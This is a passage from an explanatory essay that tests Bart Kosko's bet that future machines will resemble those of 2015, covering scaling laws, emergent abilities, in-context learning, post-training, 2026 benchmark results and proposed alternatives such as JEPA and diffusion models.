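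The result also depends on the tests. Models trained on one collection with many scientific papers, patents and computer programs did worse than those trained on the text from 2019, probably because such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The advantage of carefully selected text may also shrink in larger models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. The experiment shows that data can matter more than model design at a small scale, but we don't know the ratio of their effects in the largest models.

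Training on other models' output complicates the accounts further. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Part of an apparent efficiency gain can therefore be compute that was used to train another model.

### What if compute stopped growing?

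If better algorithms need ever larger computers, progress in algorithms might stall when the computers stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two simple formulas, in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute. The usual assumption is

capability = *A* × *T*

so an algorithm that is ten times as good always makes the model ten times as capable. For an extreme case of scale dependence, they use

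capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose both are 100, so capability is 10,000. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing, because min(1,000, 100) is still 100. If *T* then rises to 1,000 as well, capability jumps to a million. In such a world, researchers could discover excellent algorithms and get no benefit from them until somebody built a larger computer.

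Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic reading. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because their computers were getting larger. A company that expects ten times as much compute next year has little reason to look for methods that help only small models, and nobody can check whether an idea works at scale without a large computer. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount of it, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

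One of their figures suggests there is room for this. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700, far more than Gundlach and colleagues found in their small models. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because GPT-2 was much larger than those models, and training time also falls when software makes better use of the same chips.

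Compute also helps researchers find better algorithms, as Karpathy's quick experiments showed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. None of the estimates of hardware's contribution includes the discoveries that came out of such experiments.

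### What the estimates leave out

The largest omission is reinforcement learning and other post-training. Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded it, Gundlach and colleagues measured only pretraining and stopped at 2023, and the experiment on data also covered only pretraining. The omission is serious because much of the recent improvement has come from post-training. Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

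The few available figures suggest that the gains from post-training are large. Ho cites a 2023 analysis in which individual post-training techniques usually improved a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would have. Another estimate is that the first reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times as much pretraining. But these models need more compute every time someone uses them, which measures of training efficiency don't include. Developers publish too little about the compute they use for post-training for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

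A count of FLOP also misses improvements that don't reduce the number of operations. Some let chips do the same arithmetic in less time. Others keep a large training run from breaking down, like the fixes DeepSeek needed for its loss spikes. The compute-equivalent gain of these stability fixes may be close to 1 in a small test, even if a large model couldn't be trained without them.

Finally, Gundlach and colleagues point out that a compute-equivalent gain is undefined if the old method levels off before it reaches the new method's performance. A straight line, for instance, can never follow a curve closely, however long we spend adjusting its two parameters. If a network fits the curve, we can't express its advantage as a factor of compute saved, because no faster computer would have made the line fit as well.

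## Does more compute change what a system can do?

Developers can predict fairly well how far extra compute will lower a language model's loss, but they find it much harder to predict what the model will then be able to do. Kosko expects faster computers to bring richer patterns but no change in kind, so his argument depends on how a model's loss relates to its abilities.

### A formula for the loss

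Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to their losses:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *T*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text exactly. The term with *N* is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the term with *T* is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text.

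The paper's values for the five constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed about 240 of the results from a graph in the paper and got a much better fit with

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / *N*^0.3478 + 2085.43 / *T*^0.3658

For example, DeepMind trained two models with roughly the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts:

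- Gopher: 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 ≈ 2.00
- Chinchilla: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.97

So the smaller model should be slightly better, and Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on a wide range of tests.

The original constants were off for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponent of *T* too much, which makes that term about 13% too large for 100 billion tokens. The hill-climbing program that fitted the constants had also stopped before it reached the best values. Even without the rounding, the original constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.92 instead of 1.97. They also imply that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

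The ratio of 20 has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that this hardly affects the ratio. However, the ratio only minimizes the loss for a fixed amount of training compute. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, developers often train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards.

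The formula is less accurate for models that are very large or very small for the amount of text they train on. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the formula's assumption that parameters and text lower the loss independently. Its modified formula raises the sum of the parameter and text terms to an additional power. This reduced the average error in predicting the losses of models that were larger, and trained on more text, than any used for fitting. The error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on one set of training runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another.

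These formulas predict loss, not abilities. A loss of 2.00 means that the model gives the correct token a typical probability of 13.5%, and a loss of 1.97 raises this to 13.9%. Despite a difference this small, Chinchilla scored over seven percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Small differences per token add up over a longer text, and by the formula, Chinchilla should assign a typical passage of 100 tokens about 13 times the probability that Gopher does.

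Researchers have also tried to predict test scores directly from compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of open models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute. On four of six tests, the estimate for one period also worked for the next. In mathematics, the scores reached with the same compute kept rising. Before post-training, models with more compute often scored lower than models with less, so compute is a better predictor of the score developers can reach with post-training than of the score before it.

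### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores can't predict such abilities. For example, GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and four- or five-digit numbers at 175 billion. Smaller versions scored close to zero. Wei and colleagues compiled a list of 137 emergent abilities, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

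One case is close to a direct test of Kosko's view. The task is to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google later trained PaLM, which has the same basic design. Its largest version took about eight times as much compute to train as GPT-3 and did clearly better than guessing, without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

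In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model gets credit only if all of them are right. If mistakes are independent and the model never corrects them, its score is the accuracy per step raised to the power of 50:

| Accuracy per step | All 50 steps right | Longest task it completes at least half the time |
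|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 60% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 692 steps |

A steady improvement from 90% to 99% therefore looks like an ability that appears suddenly. Schaeffer also applied similarly harsh scoring to a vision model, and according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, abilities seemed to appear suddenly there too.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, finding that the loss on six emergent tasks was already improving in models that scored no better than chance. But they doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, because some occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supports their doubt. On two multiple-choice tests, performance started to improve only once the pretraining loss fell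 below a certain level, even when the researchers measured the probability of the correct choice instead of counting right answers.

Most studies train only one model of each size, which can also produce misleading jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add, using hundreds of random starting points, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that couldn't. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but someone who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one. Models with a single layer always failed, so there was a real minimum size, but it was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

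These results show that both sides are partly right. Many published jumps exaggerate how suddenly a model improved, but some abilities do appear abruptly in an individual model. It also matters whether those abilities could have been predicted. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) made tests easier by giving models hints, such as part of a worked solution. Small models that normally score zero then get some answers right, so researchers can work out how scores depend on both model size and the amount of help. Setting the help to zero in that relationship gives a forecast for the original test.

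One experiment used a stronger model to provide the help and predicted the score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute as the largest one in the fit. The usual method's forecast was 13 percentage points too low, while this method's was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%. But this method needs an existing test and, usually, worked solutions, so developers can't use it to predict an ability they haven't thought of testing.

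### When a smooth improvement changes how people use a model

Even if all-or-nothing scoring creates the jump, people often have good reasons to score this way, because one false step invalidates a proof and one wrong line can stop a program from running.

Suppose a 50-step task takes a person 60 minutes, and checking a model's attempt takes 10. If the attempt is wrong, the person has to do the whole task anyway. Using the model saves time on average only if it succeeds more than one time in six. In the simple calculation above, that requires an accuracy of about 96.5% per step. The model becomes worth using once it passes that threshold, even though nothing special happens inside it at that point.

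The table also shows that reducing the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% makes the longest feasible task about ten times as long. A model that can work for hours instead of minutes can take over different kinds of work, such as fixing a fault in a large program instead of completing a line of code. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so they may do better than the calculation suggests.

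### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a good test of whether more compute can produce something new, because nobody designed GPT-3's training specifically to teach it. A user writes a few examples of a task in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern without changing its parameters. In the GPT-3 paper, the largest model answered 34% of three-digit additions correctly with no examples, 66% with one, and 80% with several. A search of the training data for 2,000 of these problems found only 17, so the model can't have memorized most of the answers.

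Even with examples, GPT-3 did poorly on some tests. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, notes that it scored 43.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and scored well below specially trained systems on a standard collection of language tasks.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic identified part of the mechanism, which they called an induction head. It works in two steps. Suppose a text mentions "Anna Kowalski" and later contains "Anna" again.

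1. An attention head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each token, so "Kowalski" now carries a record that it followed "Anna".
2. When the model reaches the second "Anna", a head in a later layer looks for a token with that record. It finds "Kowalski" and makes it more likely as the next token.

Induction heads normally need at least two layers. In models with two or more, the heads formed during a short period early in training, and the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models showed no such change. Altering the architecture so that the heads could form more easily made the improvement come earlier, or appear in one-layer models too. The improvement was visible in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain it. For larger models, the evidence was mostly that the heads formed at the same time as the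 improvement.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar jumps in models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The study examined ten models of each size, trained from different random starting points. Some of the smallest never learned to repeat a sequence from earlier in the prompt, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, usually earlier in training. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved snapshots of a model. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the snapshot just after the jump into the one just before it, the earlier snapshot gained most of the ability.

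They also trained transformers on an artificial task in which each output depends on whether three particular bits out of 16 contain an odd or even number of 1s. Training got stuck on plateaus until attention heads focused on the right bits. When the researchers pushed attention towards those bits, the model learned almost immediately. Adding more heads also helped, which suggests one way a larger model can learn something a smaller one misses.

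Copying explains only the simplest kind of in-context learning. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that an attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and asks for the number that goes with 3. We can fit *y* = *wx* by starting at *w* = 0 and taking one step down the squared error. With a suitable step size of 0.2, the new value is

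*w* = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

so the answer is 6. A simplified attention layer without the exponential gets the same result if the keys are 1 and 2, the values are 2 and 4, and the query is 3, because 0.2 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 6. Small transformers trained on such problems learned to do roughly this. In these cases, hill climbing produced a network that does a little hill climbing of its own whenever it reads a prompt. It is much less clear whether large language models work this way.

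In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt studied 12 language models, comparing induction heads with attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". Removing these task heads harmed learning from examples more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Many of the task heads had been induction heads earlier in training. The mechanism for learning from examples therefore seems to change as models develop, and researchers can't yet fully explain it.

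Learning without changing the parameters wasn't new in 2020. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained an LSTM to do this, but only for simple mathematical functions, and they set up the training for that purpose. GPT-3 learned a general version by predicting ordinary text on a large scale. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites research by Lu and colleagues that explains many supposedly emergent abilities as a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. That leaves fewer new abilities, but in-context learning is still one of them.

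### Three ways to spend compute

Until late 2024, "more compute" mainly meant a larger pretraining run. Developers can also use it for reinforcement learning, or to let the finished model generate more text before it answers.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, combined the last two. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for its ordinary model GPT-4o. The score rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. These are the company's own results, and we can't tell from them how much of the difference came from new ability and how much from greater reliability.

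Performance can improve while total training compute falls. OpenAI hasn't published the figures, but Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, because OpenAI put more effort into post-training a smaller model.

Answering a single question takes far less compute than training a model. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so DeepSeek's largest model needs roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP to write 100,000 tokens. Its pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as a billion answers of that length. For a popular product, answering users' questions can therefore take more compute in total than training the model.

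More attempts help only if someone can tell which one is right. Kaliaperumal gave a small model 100 school mathematics problems. The model solved 58 with a single answer and 62 when it gave four answers and the most common one was counted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But at least one of the four answers was right for 79 problems. This is why extra attempts are most valuable in programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can check the result.

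### What has changed since 2015?

In 2015, neural networks classified photographs, transcribed speech, translated sentences and played Atari games. Engineers usually trained each network for one job. Today's leading models take tests that no system of 2015 could have attempted, although outsiders have checked some of the results better than others.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a system has to work out the rules by playing. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best system scored 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software it uses to compare models. The same model scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's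 context. The parameters were the same in both tests, so the software around a model can greatly affect its score.

High scores on such games may not carry over to others. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, about four times the previous record. But Kaliaperumal reports that it did no better than two other models on a separate set of puzzles. This would make sense if its training had included games similar to those in the first test.

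FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems that take experts a long time to solve. The best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch AI, which maintains the test, declared the test saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch corrected and shortened the problem set between them. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems.

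METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time. It defines length as the time a skilled person needs, and most of the tasks involve software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, a model from 2023. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Models also fail half the time on tasks of the measured length, and success on well-defined tasks doesn't guarantee success in messier everyday work.

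The claims about new mathematics are the most impressive and the least certain. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that many of the papers, published on 6 October, come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statements match the papers' claims. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and outside experts will need time to assess them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 earned all 42 points on the problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the company graded the answers itself.

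Compute didn't produce these results by itself, since methods and data improved too. But even if we discount the company claims, the independent tests show that the same model can write software, attempt research mathematics and learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, which is far more than a better version of Kosko's face recogniser could do.

### What has scale changed least?

Training still takes an enormous amount of data. A child can speak fluently by the age of 13 after hearing perhaps 100 million words, while DeepSeek's largest model trained on 33 trillion tokens, several hundred thousand times as much. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because children also see, touch and try things, and they don't learn nearly as many facts or languages.

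The scaling formula suggests that larger models won't close this gap. With the corrected constants, halving the prediction error that comes from limited text takes about 6.7 times as much text. Even a model with infinitely many parameters would need about 124 billion tokens to match Gopher, which was trained on 300 billion. That figure is an extreme extrapolation in the region where Videau and colleagues found the formula least reliable, so its exact value means little. Still, adding parameters seems to be a poor substitute for adding text.

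Models also learn surprisingly little from an individual fact in their training data. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained language models on invented facts, such as that a certain person had composed a certain piece. The models could say what the person had composed, but when asked who had composed the piece, they were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. Larger models had the same problem. When the fact was in the prompt instead, the models could answer both questions.

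In-context learning makes up for part of the inefficiency of training, because a trained model can pick up a new task from a handful of examples. Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this ability has improved quickly. But it depends on a very large amount of earlier training, and the model loses what it learns from a prompt when the text is gone, unless someone saves it or trains the model again.

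## Will future machines resemble today's?

Kosko ends his essay by betting that tomorrow's machines will look like those of 2015. He argues by induction, pointing out that methods popular in 2015 were already old. K-means dates from the 1960s, backpropagation from at least a decade before the 1980s, and a standard method of constrained optimization from Joseph-Louis Lagrange's work in 1811. Since so little had changed between Minsky's 1961 paper and 2015, he expects little to change afterwards.

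Backpropagation is an exception to the premise, since it appeared nine years after Minsky's paper and Kosko himself calls it the most popular algorithm in machine learning. One major new learning method in 54 years is still a slow rate. If such methods appear at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next 11 years is 1 − e^(−11/54), or 18%, so betting against one is sensible. But if we also count the general form of EM (1977), the policy gradient (1992), the LSTM (1997) and attention (2014), there were five in the same period, and the chance of another within 11 years rises to 64%. The result of the bet therefore depends on how large a change must be to count and on the date, which Kosko doesn't give.

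### How did the bet do from 2015 to 2026?

| | Typical in 2015 | Typical in 2026 | Is it similar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Backpropagation and gradient descent | The same, with newer optimizers | Yes |
| Architecture | Convolutional networks for images, recurrent networks for text | Transformers for text and often for images | Partly |
| Training signal and data | Labels that people attach to examples | The next token of ordinary text, then scores for the model's own attempts | Mostly not |
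| Behaviour | One job per network | One model that does many jobs on request | No |

Kosko clearly wins on the learning rule, since DeepSeek's engineers still train their largest model with backpropagation.

The bet failed on architecture within two years, when the transformer appeared. The same bet made in 2017 would have done much better, because the leading language models of 2026 are still transformers.

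The training signal changed more. Kosko described networks that learn from examples labeled by people, which limits how many examples there can be. ImageNet, the standard image collection of the time, had about 1.2 million labeled training images. DeepSeek's training text has 33 trillion tokens, more than 27 million times as many, and each serves as a correct answer without anyone having to label it.

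Learning by prediction is older than 2015, but its success with text surprised even its supporters. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he had worked on predicting video for at least ten years and hadn't expected such a simple method to work so well for text. No one could have told from a list of the algorithms available in 2015 which would matter most.

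Kosko's predictions are weakest on machines' behaviour. He expected machines to recognise "ever richer patterns", a description broad enough to cover almost any future ability, including writing software and attempting research mathematics. His essay's central inference, that unchanged algorithms mean unchanged kinds of ability, is also weaker now, because behaviour has changed a great deal while the learning rule has stayed much the same.

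### Why might the methods last?

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a reason to expect a few general methods to keep outperforming others. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, observed that researchers usually work as if the available compute were fixed. Under that assumption, the quickest way to improve a program over a few years is to build in human knowledge of the task. But compute keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it eventually outperform the hand-built ones. He names two such methods, search and learning.

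His examples begin in the 1970s, when statistical programs beat speech recognisers that contained knowledge about words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In 1997, a chess computer that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. About twenty years later, search and self-play brought similar success in Go.

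Sutton and Kosko agree about the importance of faster computers, but Sutton's history is full of methods that disappeared. The statistical speech recognisers that won in the 1970s later lost to deep learning. The general strategy of using more computation lasted, while the best algorithm changed as computers became more powerful. This fits the finding that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with compute. The Bitter Lesson therefore gives little reason to expect that today's methods will survive. It also doesn't mention any general methods that used a lot of compute and failed.

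In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued more cautiously that there was a reasonable chance, above 10%, that people would build AI able to replicate human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He recommended preparing for this case even at those odds, because researchers could start work on known techniques immediately, and because powerful AI was more likely to consist of known techniques if it arrived soon.

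Christiano also considered how much a wrong guess about the details would matter. If one design has a 25% chance of being the one people eventually use, knowing the right design in advance could make preparation at most four times as valuable as preparing for that one now. Christiano's advice makes sense even if Kosko will probably lose his bet.

The best recent evidence that future machines will resemble today's is that even the proposed successors to the transformer tend to be transformers. Diffusion language models, for example, use transformers but don't have to write one token after another. During training, a program hides random tokens in a text and the model predicts them from the rest, so the finished model can fill in several tokens at once. Some open models of this kind write about 2.5 times as fast as ordinary ones with similar accuracy.

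A widely cited study found that diffusion language models need 16 times as much training compute as ordinary autoregressive models. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to check this in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. They got a similar figure, 17.8, with the older scoring method, but 12.8 when they scored the same models in the order in which diffusion models fill in tokens. A newer design that works through text in blocks needed 7.8 times as much compute as an autoregressive model when the blocks were 32 tokens long, and 3.0 times as much when they were four tokens long.

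All of these models were transformers trained with AdamW. The figures also show why an established design is hard to displace. Suppose a diffusion model takes three times as much compute to train but 2.5 times less to answer users. It saves compute overall only if the ordinary model would use more than 3.3 times as much compute for answering users as for training. If the diffusion model takes 7.8 times as much compute to train, the threshold rises to about 11. Very short blocks probably also reduce the speed advantage, since the model fills in fewer tokens at once.

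### Who expects a break, and what have they built?

LeCun is the most prominent researcher pursuing a different approach. He left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, and raised a reported one billion dollars for a new company, AMI. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he told a conference in July 2026 that large language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence.

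LeCun gives three reasons in his interview with Manyika:

1. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because there is a limited number of them. Nobody can do this for every possible next frame of a video. Even the 16 by 16 black-and-white images from earlier come in 10⁷⁷ versions. He thinks a system should instead predict an abstract summary that leaves out the unpredictable details, just as the gas laws predict pressure without tracking each molecule.
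2. An intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. It can then try out plans before acting. LeCun says a pure language model does no such search.
3. Companies pay experts to write good answers for post-training, but there is no end to the questions people can ask, and the model can fail badly on those that the training didn't cover.

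The second objection depends on the word "pure". LeCun accepts that a system can search by generating many answers and picking the best, but he doesn't count such a system as a pure language model. Many products built on language models now do something similar, so his objection doesn't fully apply to them.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a small example. An encoder network turns each video frame into a short list of numbers. A predictor network takes this list and an action and predicts the list for the next frame. Training lowers the squared difference between the predicted list and the encoder's list for that frame.

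The encoder can minimize this loss by giving every frame the same list, which makes the predictions perfect but the model useless. Researchers call this collapse, and earlier versions needed complicated measures to prevent it. Maes and colleagues add one term to the loss, which pushes the lists to spread out like a bell curve in every direction. The program checks the spread along 1,024 random directions.

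To plan, the model receives a picture of the goal. A program samples sequences of actions and uses the predictor to estimate where each would lead. It keeps the ones that end closest to the goal, samples new ones near them, and repeats. This search is also a kind of hill climbing. The model has only 15 million parameters, trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours, and plans up to 48 times as fast as world models built on large pretrained vision networks. But its tasks are simple and simulated, such as pushing a block into position or moving between two rooms.

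Other work in this line is also about control. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that Meta's larger V-JEPA 2-AC needs about 16 seconds to plan an action, compared with about four minutes for a system that predicts pixels. In *LeWAM* (2026), Fu, Siebert and colleagues train one model both to choose actions directly and to evaluate them with its own predictions. These results are useful for robotics, but they don't test whether JEPA can match the breadth of a language model.

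LeCun's approach mainly changes what the network has to predict. LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor are both transformers, and the researchers train them with ordinary gradients. His competitors are even closer to current practice. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a world model that is an "autoregressive diffusion transformer". The model generates whole images and videos, which LeCun thinks is the wrong approach, and the company says the model improves with more training compute.

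Sutton has also become a critic of language models. He and David Silver argued in 2025 that AI will have to learn mainly from its own experience, because human data can't take it much beyond what people already know. He has suggested that language models, which rely heavily on human writing, could become another example of his bitter lesson. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked problems partly follows his approach, but he wants systems that keep learning while in use.

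Standard networks aren't good at learning continually. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on thousands of image classification tasks in succession. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about as bad as a model without hidden layers. They prevented most of this decline by continually resetting a small number of little-used units to random values. So even this method still uses backpropagation, with the resets added.

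François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, wants to combine deep learning with program search, and co-founded a company called Ndea to do so. For each new task, the system would look for a short program that solves it. If a program had ten steps and each could be any of 50 operations, there would be about 10¹⁷ programs to try. A neural network that narrowed each step to three plausible operations would leave only 59,049. AlphaEvolve has shown that a neural network can guide a search over programs. Chollet also suggested in 2024 that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 might be searching over programs written in ordinary language. If that's right, part of the change he wanted has already happened inside language models, without a new learning rule.

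Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, says the field is returning to research after a period of scaling from 2020 to 2025. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what AI can do. He thinks today's models generalize poorly, which would explain why they do better on tests than in practical work. He wouldn't describe his company's ideas, so outsiders can't evaluate his alternative. His prediction about scale will be easier to test, but if training compute keeps growing about 4.1-fold a year, a hundredfold increase will take until early 2029.

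### Can machines change in kind while the methods stay the same?

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, starts from a history much like Kosko's and reaches the opposite conclusion. Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, argues that increases in quantity often lead to new kinds of behaviour, an idea he takes from the physicist Philip Anderson. He gives four examples from machine learning:

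- Around 1995, cheap storage made it practical to learn from large amounts of data. Warren Weaver had proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM didn't publish its first statistical translation model until 1988. A gigabyte of storage cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990.
- Around 2015, more compute and data allowed deep networks to overtake simpler methods that work better on a small scale.
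- In 2020, GPT-3 showed that a large language model could learn tasks from a few examples in the prompt.
- In 2021, researchers found that small networks that had memorized their training data could suddenly start to generalize if training continued for much longer.

Since the gaps between these dates are 20, 5 and 1 years, Steinhardt concluded that trends would break more and more often. This can't be literally right. If every gap were a quarter of the previous one, infinitely many more breaks would have followed within four months of the last date. He also acknowledges that his choice of examples may have biased the list, as may the fact that recent events are easier to remember.

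The examples also differ in kind. The storage and compute cases are about which methods researchers preferred, while GPT-3 gained a new ability, and the 2021 networks were tiny and just trained for longer. In an appendix to the essay, Steinhardt admits that extrapolating from four cases is "pretty sketchy" and turns to other sciences, especially biology, where he finds that such changes are very common. That makes it reasonable to expect some surprises, but we can't predict from it how many there will be or when.

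His conclusion has held up better than the trend he drew from the dates. Since 2022, models have gone from giving short answers to producing long chains of thought, and from completing lines of code to doing software tasks that take a skilled person hours. But these changes came from reinforcement learning and extra compute per answer as well as from scale. The evidence supports the weaker claim that machines can change in kind without a new learning rule when developers combine larger scale with new training signals and new ways of running the model.

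### What if compute or data runs short?

Kosko's bet depends on computers continuing to get faster. Training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and Moore's law contributes a factor of about 1.4 to that growth. If the rest had to come from higher spending, the cost of a training run would rise from one billion dollars today to about 200 billion in five years. Specialised chips improve faster than Moore's law, so the real increase would be smaller, but spending can't grow like this for long. Politics also limits growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

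A shortage of compute could stall progress in algorithms, but it could also lead researchers to methods that work within a fixed amount of compute. Those methods might look quite different from today's.

Data may run short sooner. Efficiently using 100 times as much compute takes about ten times as much text, which would be 330 trillion tokens for DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that limited data quantity and quality are already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs.

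So far, developers have mostly responded with known methods. They filter text more carefully, pay experts for demonstrations, and build environments for reinforcement learning. Forethought expects this to become harder once models are better than the experts, because developers will then have to create better examples than any that exist.

A method that learned from as little data as a person does would be a much clearer break with the methods of 2015 than the transformer was. Forethought points out that such a method could spread quickly, because learning algorithms transfer between fields much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both games with the same learning algorithm. Nobody has yet shown a general method that learns as efficiently as people do.

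### Could AI systems invent the new algorithms?

AI systems already do some of the work of AI research, and the companies report large effects. According to figures Cunningham and colleagues collected, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that its models used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

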